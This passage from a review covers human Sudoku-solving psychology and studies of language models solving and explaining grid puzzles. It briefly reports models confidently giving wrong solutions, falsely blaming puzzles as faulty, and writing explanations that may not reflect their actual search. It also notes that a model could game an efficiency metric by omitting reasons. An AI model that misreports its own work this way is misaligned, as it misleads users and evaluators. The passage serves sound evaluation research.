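Behrens then varied the question. One group saw a marked cell and had to find its digit. The other saw a marked box and had to place a given digit in it. Both groups solved the same 36 puzzles, half of which required a naked single and half a hidden single. The results for the 46 participants who got at least 75% right were:

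| Question | Technique required | Mean time (seconds) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which digit goes in this cell? | Naked single | 24.7 | 98% |
| Which digit goes in this cell? | Hidden single | 33.7 | 93% |
| Where in this box does this digit go? | Naked single | 43.3 | 90% |
| Where in this box does this digit go? | Hidden single | 8.7 | 100% |

The same hidden singles took almost four times as long when the question was about a cell. Neither type of single was easier under both questions, so an experiment that uses only one question can't establish a general order of difficulty.

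The question doesn't explain everything, however, because beginners still preferred naked singles in Lee and colleagues' first experiment, which had no marked cells. Experience also seems to matter. Behrens collected 253 people's solutions to the same 4×4 Sudoku, which they could fill in any order. Among people who played less than once a year, 43% started with a naked single, 16% started with a hidden single, and most of the rest entered a wrong digit. Among the 22 who played several times a week, 23% started with a naked single and 77% with a hidden single. This comparison is between different people, so it doesn't prove that practice changes anyone's preference, but it suggests that the same order won't suit both groups.

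Behrens also objects to the term relational complexity, which originally meant the number of things a person has to keep in mind *at the same time*. A solver can check a row, then a column, then a box, and forget each before moving on. Checking more units would then take longer but wouldn't strain memory more, and so wouldn't cause more mistakes.

To test this, Behrens gave all 58 original participants hidden singles that required two to five units. When the question named the digit, the mean time rose from 6.3 to 12.6 seconds, while accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%. When the question marked a cell, the mean time rose from 22.0 to 36.0 seconds, while accuracy stayed between 86% and 88%. Lee and colleagues had also found a reliable trend in time but not in accuracy in their second experiment. The number of units therefore seems to measure how much checking a step takes, not how hard it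 is to grasp.

### How long a mental step takes

Researchers cannot time a mental step directly, but they can estimate its duration by comparing tasks that require different numbers of steps. Behrens, Kühn and Jäkel (2024), in *Connecting process models to response times through Bayesian hierarchical regression analysis*, illustrate this with data from 12-year-olds doing simple addition. Some children work out 3 + 5 by starting at 5 and counting up three. If each count takes *a* seconds, and reading the problem and answering take *b* seconds, the expected time for *x* counts is

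time = *a* × *x* + *b*

The estimates were 0.43 seconds for *a* and 1.72 seconds for *b*, so 3 + 5 should take about 3.0 seconds. The researchers assumed that each count varies randomly in length, so times should spread out more as the number of counts grows. They used the children's own accounts to determine which answers came from counting and which from memory.

The basic step in their analysis of Sudoku is a scan, a search of one row, column or box for one digit. The number of scans a solver makes is unknown and depends partly on luck. To rule out a 3, for instance, a solver may find one on the first scan or only on the third. The researchers therefore simulated the solving process 1,000 times for each type of puzzle and question.

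A hidden single takes three to six scans if the solver knows the digit, because the solver has to rule out only three other open cells in the box. A naked single takes 11 to 20 scans, even if the solver knows which cell to fill, because the solver has to check all nine digits. When the question suggests the wrong technique, the solver first does the work for that technique and then tries the other one on up to three remaining options.

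Fitting this model to the response times gave an average of 1.5 seconds per scan (95% interval 1.2 to 1.8 seconds) and 2.6 seconds for everything else. The predictions below use these averages and the mean number of simulated scans.

| Question and technique | Mean scans | Predicted time (seconds) | Observed time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit given, hidden single | 4.3 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Cell given, naked single | 15.2 | 25.2 | 24.7 |
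| Cell given, hidden single | 27.2 | 43.1 | 33.7 |
| Digit given, naked single | 38.4 | 59.8 | 43.3 |

The first two predictions are very close. The third is too high, probably because about half of the people who saw a marked cell often started with digit-based reasoning anyway. The fourth needs another explanation, because nearly everyone who was given a digit started with it. That group may have scanned faster than the overall average. The full model gives each person their own speed and their own tendency to start with either technique, and it fits these two conditions well.

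An earlier version of the model assumed that everyone started with the technique the question suggested. It estimated about 1.5 seconds per scan but 7.3 seconds for everything else, and up to 25 seconds for some people, which suggested that the model left out much of what people did. Allowing people to start with the other technique improved the model's predictions for unseen data.

The estimate still depends on the model. An analysis in Behrens's thesis that pooled all participants and included the puzzles with two to five units gave an estimate of 0.96 seconds per scan. Both analyses assume that people scan one unit at a time, and response times alone can seldom show whether mental steps happen one after another or in parallel. But one to two seconds per scan is plausible. In an experiment by Qin and colleagues that Behrens describes, people who had practised the day before filled a marked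 cell in a 4×4 grid in 1.5 seconds if they needed one unit, and in 2.9 seconds if they needed two or three.

### Mistakes and how people recover from them

People misread rows and forget which digits they guessed, which a ranking program never does. Behrens observed this most clearly with Straights, a puzzle in which no digit may repeat in a row or column and each unbroken run of white cells must contain consecutive digits in some order. Nine people thought aloud while filling 126 cells. The most accurate needed 127 entries, including one to correct a typing error, while the least accurate needed 483.

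That person often entered a digit that was merely possible, and in the first puzzle had not yet understood all the rules. Several participants seemed not to realise at first that each puzzle had only one solution, so a digit that broke no rule could still be wrong. When a contradiction appeared, the weaker solvers changed entries at random or cleared the grid. During the session, they got better at remembering which digits they had guessed, so they could remove those and keep the ones they had deduced.

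Across the thesis's experiments, more experienced players tended to search mentally, so the grid holds no record of the search. They would test a digit in their heads and, if it led to a contradiction within two or three moves, enter the alternative.

These observations are less systematic than the timing results, and the most detailed accounts of human solving mostly describe people who solve well. Behrens coded the Straights transcripts of only three participants, who made few errors and talked a lot, because the reasoning of people who guess often or build on earlier mistakes is hard to analyse. The timing experiment also excluded 12 people with low accuracy, ten of them from the group that had to place a given digit.

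### Learning a hidden single without being able to explain it

Nam and McClelland (2024), in *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, studied whether people who have learned a technique can describe it. They recruited 271 adults who appeared to have no experience of Sudoku and guided them through a hidden single in one puzzle, without stating a general rule. The participants then worked through 25 practice puzzles, with explanations of any mistakes, and 64 test puzzles, with feedback only on whether they were right.

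Each puzzle had a marked cell in a marked row or column. Two digits appeared three times each on the grid. One was the answer, and the other could also have gone in another cell of that row or column. A participant who noticed only that these digits were common would be right half the time.

Only 88 people, about a third, met the researchers' standard for mastering the technique during practice. Most of the others seemed to settle on guessing between the two common digits. More than half of those who succeeded did so by the third practice puzzle, and 94% by the tenth. They had no trouble when the test used different digits. Switching between rows and columns initially slowed them by about a quarter.

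At the end, participants solved one more puzzle and explained their method in enough detail for someone else to copy it. Two raters judged the explanations. The researchers focused on 80 people who had mastered the technique, stayed accurate throughout the test and solved the final puzzle. Both raters considered 60 of the explanations valid. At least one rater found the other 20 vague, incomplete or uninformative, though none was clearly wrong.

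| Explanation | People | Correct in practice | Correct in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 60 | 87.3% | 95.2% |
| Unclear | 20 | 91.8% | 92.1% |

People with valid explanations did better on the test, which mostly used new variations of the puzzle. This fits the researchers' suggestion that working out an explicit method helps people apply it elsewhere. But the difference was only about two puzzles out of 64, and the same people had done worse during practice. A quarter of these successful solvers could not clearly describe a method they applied correctly more than nine times out of ten.

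Some people also seem to give valid explanations for answers they guessed. Among people who had apparently guessed throughout the test but got the final puzzle right, 12% of the ratings were "valid". Some of them may have worked out the method on the last puzzle, while others may have guessed the answer and repeated what they remembered from the tutorial.

### Are people's own reports faithful?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much of their own thinking people can report. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the processes behind their judgements and instead offer reasons that sound plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none spontaneously mentioned its position. Nam and McClelland acknowledge that some participants in their experiment may similarly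 have come up with a method only when asked, and then believed they had used it all along.

Ericsson and Simon, whose work is the main defence of think-aloud studies, argued that the reliability of a report depends on how the researcher obtains it. Behrens summarises the three levels they distinguish:

- At level 1, people say aloud what they are already thinking in words.
- At level 2, they put other conscious thoughts, such as mental images, into words.
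- At level 3, they explain or justify what they are doing, which requires thoughts they might not otherwise have had.

The first two levels slow people down but generally don't change how they solve a problem. Level 3 often does change it and can improve performance. In an experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, Berardi-Coletta and colleagues asked some participants how they were deciding on each move. These participants later did much better on a larger version than people who had simply thought aloud or worked in silence. Silently considering the question helped about as much, so the benefit came from reflecting rather than speaking.

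The Sudoku studies used different kinds of report. Behrens asked people to think aloud while solving, aiming for levels 1 and 2. Lee and colleagues asked for a written justification of each digit, which is level 3 and may have made their beginners more methodical than usual. Nam and McClelland asked for a general account after about 90 puzzles, when participants may have forgotten details or become too practised to notice them. A model's written explanation is most like the last two kinds, because it is a justification meant for a reader.

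Behrens cites a 2011 review by Fox and colleagues as evidence that thinking aloud can give accurate information under the right conditions, such as when the task has a correct answer. But an accurate report can still be incomplete. The psychologist Karl Duncker wrote in 1945 that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

One of the Straights solvers shows what a report can omit. Before entering the first digit of a puzzle, this person commented only that a row needed a 5, which could not go in three of its four open cells. An eye tracker showed that the solver first looked over all the given digits for 17 seconds, then spent more than 20 seconds moving between several columns and that row. In the last 20 seconds, the solver looked along the row and at the 5s that ruled out the three cells. The comment fits the eye movements in those last seconds, so it was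 probably a faithful account of that part of the solving. But it covered less than half of the time the solver had spent and left out every unsuccessful attempt.

Brain imaging has so far revealed little about the individual steps people take. Williams, Williamson and Brooks (2026), in *Neural correlates of Sudoku play*, reviewed six studies with 10 to 33 participants each. In one, older adults solved simple puzzles that required using either a row or a column, and harder ones that required using both. Activity in two neighbouring regions towards the back of the brain fell further during the harder puzzles. This suggests that the number of units a solver must use affects brain activity as well as solving times. Such comparisons can distinguish harder deductions from easier ones, but they don't show whether someone found a digit through a naked single, a hidden single or a guess.

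### Rankings as descriptions of human thought

Some psychological evidence supports the entries in a technique ranking. People who had never played Sudoku worked out naked singles, hidden singles and naked pairs with no instruction beyond the rules, and described them in terms that players would recognise.

The order of difficulty has much less support. Which type of single was easier depended on the question and probably on experience, and beginners found naked pairs easier than pointing when they could see the candidates. A ranking might describe one kind of solver in one setting, such as a regular player working on paper without notes, but it would need to be tested on that kind of solver.

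People also don't choose techniques the way most ranking programs do. In another of Behrens's experiments, 19 people thought aloud while solving twenty 4×4 Sudokus. Apart from filling the last cell of a unit, one technique would have been enough for every puzzle, but everyone used at least two. Most people consistently favoured certain techniques. Seven regularly treated two open cells and their two missing digits as one problem, then filled both cells in quick succession. A program such as HoDoKu would record this as two singles.

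On average, about eight rules could have justified each digit in that experiment. Behrens needed the participants' comments and mouse movements to tell which rule they had used, and even then could not always decide. In a later experiment, participants clicked the cells that mattered for each deduction, which made their reasoning easier to classify. The participants fell into four groups with different preferences, and their choices also depended on where on the grid they had just been working.

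A model's explanation would therefore resemble a program that ranks techniques by difficulty, more than a person, if it always used the easiest technique available anywhere on the grid. A human-like explanation would be more likely to stay near the last digit placed, return to a few favourite techniques, and sometimes use a harder technique when an easier one was available elsewhere.

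## Human ratings of explanations written by language models

Maiya and colleagues asked people who knew Sudoku to rate the explanations that o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, gave for twenty 6×6 puzzles. The raters rarely thought that the explanations justified the solutions. However, the study is small, and some details of its method limit the conclusions that the ratings support.

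### A set of graded 6×6 puzzles

A 6×6 Sudoku uses the digits 1 to 6 and has six boxes, each two rows high and three columns wide. The researchers generated 2,293 of these puzzles with Z3, a general-purpose logic solver. They took completed grids and removed digits in random order until removing any other digit would have allowed a second solution. About 96% of the puzzles start with 9 to 11 digits filled in.

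They graded the puzzles by Explainer rating.

| Grade | Explainer rating | What the puzzle requires | Share of puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0–1.2 | Hidden singles in boxes | 73.4% |
| Medium | 1.5 | Hidden singles in rows or columns | 20.1% |
| Hard | 1.7–2.5 | More complex deductions, but no written candidates | 1.6% |
| Fiendish | 2.6–6.0 | Written candidates and advanced techniques | 3.4% |
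| Diabolical | 6.2 or more | Forcing chains | 1.5% |

Hidden singles alone are enough to solve 93.5% of the puzzles. To check whether the Explainer ratings reflect difficulty for people, two of the researchers solved 20 puzzles and scored each from 1 to 5. Their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the Explainer ratings, and their individual scores had a correlation of 0.80 with each other.

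Averaging two people's scores cancels some of their individual quirks, which raises the correlation, so this result doesn't mean that the program rated difficulty better than either person. If rank correlations behave roughly like ordinary ones here, each person's scores would have had a correlation of about 0.83 with the program's, much the same as with the other person's. The result fits Pelánek's finding that Explainer ratings predict solving times fairly well, but adds little to that finding because it comes from only two people, both of whom worked on the study.

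### What the models solved

Four small or medium-sized open models attempted all 2,293 puzzles. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B solved one puzzle each, and the other two solved none. Gemma still got 50% of cells right, including the givens (the digits already filled in). If it copied those correctly, it got about 8 of the other 26 cells right, compared with about 4 for random guessing. Mistral-7B got only 22% of cells right. In most puzzles, the givens made up more than 22% of the cells, so Mistral must often have failed to copy them.

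The much stronger o1-preview solved 59% of a random sample of 100 puzzles. It solved 65% of the 20 puzzles that the researchers used to study explanations, which is surprising because they had deliberately included more hard puzzles in that set.

The results by grade are also hard to reconcile. In the set of 20, o1-preview solved every Easy and Medium puzzle and 40% of the Diabolical ones. A random sample of 100 should contain about 93 Easy or Medium puzzles, and o1-preview failed on 41 of the 100. Even if it failed on all of the roughly 7 harder puzzles, it must also have failed on about 34 of the Easy and Medium ones. Its perfect record on those grades in the smaller set was therefore probably due to luck or a different prompt.

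The prompt also matters for the explanations. In the only prompt that Maiya and colleagues print, they tell the model to use logical reasoning, not code, and to "only provide the final grid". They don't say how they asked for explanations. The model may have been unable to justify its moves, or it may never have been told to justify each one. Lee and colleagues gave their beginners that instruction.

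### What the raters thought of the explanations

The raters were a faculty member and two graduate students, all connected to the project and experienced with Sudoku. Two of them judged each explanation, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it justified the solution, whether it was detailed and easy to follow, and whether it helped the reader understand solving strategies. Each question received 40 answers.

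| Question | Yes | Maybe | No | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 5% | 52.5% | 42.5% | 0.6 |
| Clarity | 7.5% | 32.5% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Educational value | 2.5% | 52.5% | 45% | 0.6 |

Weighted kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, and gives more weight to a disagreement between yes and no than to one between yes and maybe. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters agreed reasonably well on justification and educational value, but less well on clarity.

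Only 2 of the raters' 40 answers on justification were "yes". The model solved 13 of the 20 puzzles, so for at least 11 correct solutions, neither rater thought the explanation clearly justified the answer. The raters commented that the model often gave the right digit but rarely gave a reason for it. They also complained that it misused basic terms and followed no systematic order.

This is decent evidence that o1-preview could reach a correct grid without giving an adequate argument for it. The "no" answers (42.5%) are harder to interpret because seven explanations led to a wrong grid, which no sound argument can do. Those seven received 14 of the 40 answers on justification, so they could account for most of the 17 "no" answers. The researchers don't give separate ratings for the puzzles the model solved. In the most favourable case for the model, the raters answered "maybe" for nearly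 all of its correct solutions.

The raters saw no human explanations for comparison, so it is also unclear how well a person would have done. Nam and McClelland found that even people who solve puzzles correctly can struggle to explain how. Two of the three questions about o1-preview concerned how well it communicated, so the model could have received lower ratings for a confusing style even where its logic was sound.

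Maiya and colleagues conclude that the model could not give "consistent, faithful explanations for its reasoning process". Their results support a narrower claim, because the raters read only what the model wrote for the user, not its hidden reasoning, and so could not compare the text with the model's reasoning process. An explanation that lists digits without reasons isn't necessarily unfaithful, because it may make no claim about how the model found them.

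The researchers also did not use their Explainer ratings to check the explanations. For instance, they could have looked for any that claimed to solve a Fiendish or Diabolical puzzle with singles alone. They had the information to do this for all 20 explanations, but they compared difficulty only with whether the model got the grid right.

### When a solver supplies the reasoning

Three of the same researchers later gave the model the argument and asked it only to put that argument into words. Pacheco, Somenzi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Explaining Hitori Puzzles*. In Hitori, the solver shades cells in a grid of numbers so that no number appears twice unshaded in a row or column, no two shaded cells share an edge, and all the unshaded cells connect.

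A logic solver can prove that a Hitori puzzle has only one solution, but the proof is usually unreadable. For one 5×5 puzzle it ran to 82,438 characters. The researchers' tool breaks the argument into short steps instead:

1. Z3 finds the solution using all the rules.
2. For each undecided cell, the tool assumes the opposite of what is true in the solution and looks for a contradiction, without using the full connection rule.
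3. It chooses the cell with the shortest proof. If no cell has such a proof, it shows a picture of how the wrong choice would separate the unshaded cells.
4. A language model turns the written proof into an explanation.
5. The tool adds the cell to the known facts and returns to step 2.

For the same 5×5 puzzle, the written proofs averaged 159 characters. In one typical proof, r1c5 and r2c5 share an edge, so they cannot both be shaded, and r1c5 is already shaded. The model only has to write that r2c5 must therefore stay unshaded.

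The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 on a sample of 275 steps. The prompt included three worked examples, the meaning of each part of the proof, the two previous steps, and a record of which cells were already shaded or unshaded. One version of this record covered every cell decided so far, and another covered only the cells that mattered for the step.

The researchers then rated each explanation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on whether it was correct, clear, and concise, used only relevant facts, covered everything in the proof that a good explanation needed, and contained false statements. For false statements, a lower score is better.

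| Steps | Cells recorded | Correct | Relevant | Complete | False statements | Clear | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | All | 2.96 | 4.02 | 4.24 | 2.52 | 4.24 | 3.82 |
| Trivial | Relevant | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.94 | 2.40 | 4.30 | 4.22 |
| Complex | All | 4.48 | 4.74 | 4.44 | 1.42 | 4.34 | 3.12 |
| Complex | Relevant | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.52 | 1.64 | 4.34 | 3.28 |

Oddly, the model did worse on the trivial steps than on the complex ones. Pacheco and colleagues think it tended to overcomplicate very short proofs and add false claims. The worked examples in the prompt also looked more like the complex steps.

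However, different pairs of raters judged the trivial and complex steps, so part of the gap may come from the raters. On the trivial steps, one rater gave an average of 3.40 for false statements and the other gave 1.68. One of them was stricter about imprecise wording and tended to mark an explanation's facts as irrelevant after judging the explanation incorrect. On the complex steps, the raters' average scores for conciseness were 4.56 and 1.96, so the averages of just over 3 in the table don't reflect either rater's view.

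Two explanations in the paper, both by ChatGPT-4o, show the kinds of error involved. In one, r1c4 lies between two 3s. Shaded cells cannot touch, so shading r1c4 would *force* both 3s to stay unshaded, which would break the rule against repeats. The model wrote that shading r1c4 would "allow" both 3s to stay unshaded, which is not a contradiction. A strict reader will mark the explanation wrong because it leaves out a step that a lenient reader would supply.

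The other mistake is more serious. While explaining why r1c2 must be unshaded, the model wrote that r2c5 "must remain unshaded", then treated r2c5 as shaded in the next line. The solver's proof and the conclusion were both correct, but the model introduced a contradiction when it put the proof into words. The researchers use this explanation twice to illustrate their tool and don't mention the error, so even experts can apparently miss such errors when the conclusion is right. Similarly, one of the worked examples in their own prompt lists three cells as unshaded and then explains that they are shaded.

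The scores look much better than o1-preview's, but the two studies are hard to compare because they used different puzzles, models and rating scales, and the Hitori raters judged one step at a time. Explaining a whole puzzle is harder because every step has to be right. If a model had a 95% chance of explaining each step correctly, it would explain all 26 empty cells of a typical 6×6 Sudoku correctly only about a quarter of the time.

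Even a perfect score in the Hitori study would not show how the language model solves puzzles, because the model did not solve any. Z3 found the solution, the tool chose the step and supplied the proof, and the model described the proof. An accurate description is valid and faithful to that proof, but it doesn't explain how Z3 found the solution, because the tool builds the short proofs only after the answer is known.

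Pacheco and colleagues also tried a small Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between cells. On its own, a model could solve the puzzle but could not explain the solution satisfactorily. With a proof in the prompt, it gave a more detailed argument. So a reader who sees only a good explanation can't tell whether the model used that argument to solve the puzzle or received it from another program afterwards.

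### How well newer models solve Sudoku

Most later studies have tested whether models can solve puzzles, not whether they can explain them. The best known is Sudoku-Bench, a set of 100 puzzles from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Seely, Imajuku and colleagues (2025), in *Sudoku-Bench*, describe 15 puzzles on 4×4 grids, 15 on 6×6 grids and 70 on 9×9 grids. Twenty of the 9×9 puzzles are ordinary Sudokus, and most of the rest of the set add unusual rules. The models had to solve them without running code or using other tools. These are some of the results when they had to give the whole solution in one response:

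| Model | 4×4 | 6×6 | 9×9 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 73.3% | 6.7% | 2.9% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

When models failed, they most often gave a wrong solution with confidence. In other cases, they gave up, or wrote that the rules contradicted each other or that information was missing. Sakana AI had seen similar failures in earlier tests, where a model would place digits that seemed to fit, reach a contradiction near the end, and then give the false explanation that the puzzle was faulty.

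To encourage models to reason more like people, the researchers chose many puzzles that depend on an initial insight, which solvers call the break-in. One of them, Ascension, starts with an empty 9×9 grid. The digits along each arrow must add up to the digit in its circle, and cells a knight's move apart must differ. An expert noticed after about four and a half minutes that the circled digits had to increase in a particular order, which eventually forces one of them to be 6. The expert finished the puzzle in about 35 minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the rules but soon turned to trying digits and failed.

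Gemini solved the 6×6 puzzle Sumthings by mixing deduction with search. Box borders divide each blue line into segments whose digits have the same sum. On two of the lines, one segment had four different digits, which add up to at least 10, and another had two different digits, which add up to at most 11, so each line's segments had to add up to 10 or 11. Gemini showed that two of the four possible pairs of sums for these lines were impossible, then tried digits in the remaining two until only one solution remained. If its explanation had included only the sums, a reader might have thought that it solved the whole puzzle by deduction.

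Seely and colleagues took these descriptions from the model's written reasoning, which for Ascension was only a summary. The descriptions are good evidence of what the models wrote, but weaker evidence of how the models worked on the puzzles. The benchmark's scores depend only on the digits, so a model that searches gets the same credit as one that finds the intended insight.

Scores have risen since then. The newsletter Generative AI Art reports that GPT-5 solved 33% of Sudoku-Bench, roughly double the previous best. In the original results, o3-mini had already solved 2.9% of the 9×9 puzzles (two of 70), although the newsletter calls GPT-5 the first AI to solve a full 9×9 Sudoku. In March 2026, GPT-5 at high effort had the highest score on the 9×9 puzzles, 25.7% (18 of 70), according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks benchmark results.

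Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, including 15 ordinary Sudokus. GPT-5.2 did best on Sudoku. At its highest effort setting, it solved 3 of the 15 in a single response, according to The Aggregate Digest. Waugh reports 5 solved, but that figure also counts attempts in which the model could make moves, check the grid for broken rules and start again. These tools helped a lot across all kinds of puzzle. Of the 84 puzzles it attempted both ways, GPT-5.2 solved 20.2% in a single response and 56.0% with the tools. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of a set of 30 puzzles in a single response and 30% with the tools.

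A model with these tools can search by placing a digit, checking the grid and undoing the move, so a faithful explanation would have to mention any digits the model tried and withdrew. The checker can't assess whether the model had a good reason for a move. It reports problems such as a repeated digit in a row. In the worked row from earlier, it would accept a 2 in r5c3 because no other cell in the row contains a 2 yet, although the answer is 5. It would also accept the 5 if the model had guessed it.

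Limits on response length also affect the results. Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026), in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用* ("Applying the HRM Model to Sudoku-Bench"), tested models on 100 ordinary Nikoli Sudokus and limited most responses to 8,192 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved none in a single response. When it placed one digit at a time, it solved 4% and placed about five correct digits on average before making a mistake or stopping. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually reached the token limit before finishing, and it solved 2% when the limit was removed.

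They compared these models with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network that other researchers had trained on 1,000 Sudokus. It repeatedly updates its internal state and then outputs the finished grid without writing any steps. It solved 98% of the Nikoli puzzles. About half of these are fairly easy by Eisenkolb-Vaithyanathan's measure, but the result still shows that a network can become very good at Sudoku without producing any explanation.

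In *Sudoku Sage*, Gillespie, Serov and colleagues (2026) showed a model a grid as text, asked for one move at a time, and counted the move as correct if it matched the solution. Accuracy was high when few cells were empty and fell sharply as the grids got emptier. Pelánek found that the number of givens is a weak predictor of how long people take to solve a puzzle, so the model may have struggled with emptier grids for different reasons than people do. The study can't show what those reasons were, because it scored a lucky guess between two candidates the same as a move deduced from a hidden single.

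Companies have since replaced all the models tested in these studies. Current models can probably solve more puzzles, but it is much less clear whether they also explain their solutions better. People don't seem to have rated frontier models' explanations of Sudoku or similar puzzles in any study from 2026, so the ratings of o1-preview are still the most direct evidence. A new study could easily fix several problems with those ratings by publishing the prompt used to request explanations, rating solved and unsolved puzzles separately, and mixing in explanations written by people without telling the raters which are which.

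## Automatic checking of reasoning traces

Rating explanations by hand is slow. In the o1-preview study, two people had to read each explanation, and they rated only twenty. A reasoning trace can be many times longer than an explanation. A program could process that much text, but only after the prose is converted into statements that the program can compare with the grid.

### From sentences to claims

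Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, built a system that automatically checks reasoning traces for grid puzzles. They gave four models 21 kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku. They analysed traces from only the three open models because GPT-5's traces are not available. They prompted the models for the final grid without an explanation, so the traces are the models' working rather than accounts written for a reader.

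Their main demonstration uses Tents, a puzzle in which the solver places a tent next to each tree. No two tents may touch, even diagonally, and numbers at the edge give the tents in each row and column. In one short example, written by a person, the solver reasons that the tree in the corner at r4c1 can only have its tent in r3c1 or r4c2. Column 2 has no tents, so the tent goes in r3c1. That passage contains five atomic claims, each of which states a single fact:

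1. There is a tree in r4c1.
2. Its tent can only go in r3c1 or r4c2, which follows from claim 1.
3. Column 2 has no tents.
4. There is no tent in r4c2, which follows from claim 3.
5. There is a tent in r3c1, which follows from claims 2 and 4.

Drawing an arrow from each premise to its conclusion gives a graph of the argument. The system builds such graphs for real traces in four stages:

1. It extracts claims twice. In one pass, fixed text patterns find claims and GPT-5.2 completes them. In the other, GPT-5.2 reads the text from scratch.
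2. GPT-5.2 screens the merged list and discards any claim that the text doesn't support.
3. For each remaining claim, the smaller model GPT-5-mini reads the trace up to that point and chooses at most one rule, from a fixed list, that links the claim to earlier ones. If the trace clearly relies on a premise that is not among the extracted claims, the model inserts a placeholder called C_MISSING.
4. A program checks placements against the known solution, and claims about the clues against the starting puzzle.

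The prompt for Tents tells the extracting model to record the candidates exactly as the trace lists them, even if they look wrong. Without this instruction, a capable model might correct the mistakes that the check is supposed to find.

The program does not check claims that depend on how much of the grid is full at that moment, such as "two tents remain in row 3", because Berdoz and colleagues considered tracking the partly filled grid through free text too fragile. In their Tents traces, such claims averaged at most 14% for any model and puzzle size. The share would probably be larger in Sudoku, where solvers constantly refer to the digits already in a row.

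### The claim types and rules for Sudoku

The appendix also defines what to extract from Sudoku traces. There are six types of claim:

| Claim type | What it states |
|---|---|
| Assign | A cell holds a digit |
| Cand | A cell can or cannot hold certain digits |
| UnitHas | A row, column or box already has a digit |
| UnitMissing | A unit still lacks certain digits |
| UnitPlaces | A digit can go only in certain cells of a unit |
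| Contradiction | A trial has led to an impossible position |

Some of the rules that link these claims correspond to familiar moves. One eliminates a digit from a cell because it already appears in the cell's row, column or box. Another places the only digit left for a cell (a naked single), and a third places the last digit missing from a unit.

A single rule covers all the advanced techniques, including X-wings, XY-wings, swordfish, chains and unique rectangles. It applies only if the trace names the technique or describes it unmistakably. The system doesn't check whether the pattern is on the grid. If a model writes "by an X-wing, r2c3 is not 7", the system can record an advanced technique with a placeholder as its only premise. The claim then passes as long as r2c3 is not 7 in the solution, even if the grid never contained an X-wing.

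Two more rules deal with search. When a model writes something like "suppose r2c3 is 7", the system puts that assumption and everything derived from it in a separate branch. One rule records which claims in the branch contradict each other. The other, contradiction discharge, uses the contradiction to reject the assumption in the main argument, concluding in this case that r2c3 is not 7. It requires exactly one assumption and a contradiction from the same branch. Nothing else in a branch may support a claim outside it.

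The corresponding rule for Tents is looser, because it also lets a trace confirm an assumption that has led to no contradiction. Such a step may describe what a model did, but it isn't a valid deduction, since a wrong guess can go many moves without causing a contradiction. A checker that tests validity would have to count the step as a guess.

### How much of a trace supports the answer

Once a trace is a graph, a program can work backwards from the claims that state the solution and mark every claim that contributed to them. Dividing the number of marked claims by the total gives the share of claims that support the solution. This share averaged 43% in a sample of 35 Tents traces that reached the right answer, and was 33% in ten traces that reached a wrong answer.

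Berdoz and colleagues also define a measure called reasoning flow efficiency:

η = (log |V| − H) / (log |V| − log |C\*|)

Here |V| is the number of claims in the trace, |C\*| is the number needed to state the solution, and H measures how widely the argument is spread over the claims. One unit of "flow" is divided equally among the claims that have no premises, and each claim's flow is then divided equally among the claims that follow from it. If *p* is a claim's share of all the flow that passes through the graph, H is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all claims.

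The naked single in r1c3 of the 4×4 grid gives a tiny example. Suppose r1c3 is the only cell left to fill, so |C\*| = 1. The trace has three premises (row 1 has a 1, column 3 has a 4, and the box has a 2) and one conclusion (r1c3 is 3). Each premise starts with a third of the flow, and the conclusion receives all of it. The shares are 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. With logarithms to base 2, H is 1.79, and

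η = (2 − 1.79) / (2 − 0) ≈ 0.10

If the trace also includes the unused fact that row 4 has a 3, the efficiency falls to 0.08, and the share of claims that support the solution falls from 100% to 80%.

The example also shows that a complete argument with nothing unnecessary in it can score far below 1. A chain in which every claim follows from the one before scores 0, because the same flow passes through each claim and H is at its maximum. This is odd, since Berdoz and colleagues describe H as low when the reasoning follows a single path. Their conference slides associate a score of 1 with a model that does all its deduction internally. Efficiency therefore can't show whether an explanation is complete, and a model might raise its score by leaving out reasons.

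The measure does separate traces that look the same by other standards. Qwen3 235B solved one Tents puzzle twice, once with an efficiency of 0.362 and once, after much more wandering, with 0.059. Across 85 traces of solved Tents puzzles, the main correlations were:

| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and number of tokens | −0.05 |
| Efficiency and share of claims that support the solution | 0.55 |
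| Efficiency and share of claims that are correct | 0.33 |
| Efficiency and how deep in the argument the first error comes | 0.28 |
| Efficiency and number of claims | −0.33 |
| Share of claims that support the solution and share that are correct | 0.58 |
| Number of tokens and amount of checking relative to solving | 0.53 |

Longer traces were no more efficient, and the models used the extra text mostly to check answers they had already found. The correlation of 0.55 is partly built in, because the formula penalises unused claims. The correlation of 0.58 is more informative, because the definitions don't require claims that support the solution to be true more often. But the traces come from only 12 puzzles, three of each of four sizes, which several models solved several times, so the 85 traces are less independent than the sample size suggests.

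The share of claims that support the solution seems more useful than efficiency for checking explanations, because it is easier to interpret and doesn't penalise a direct chain of deductions.

### How reliable the extraction is

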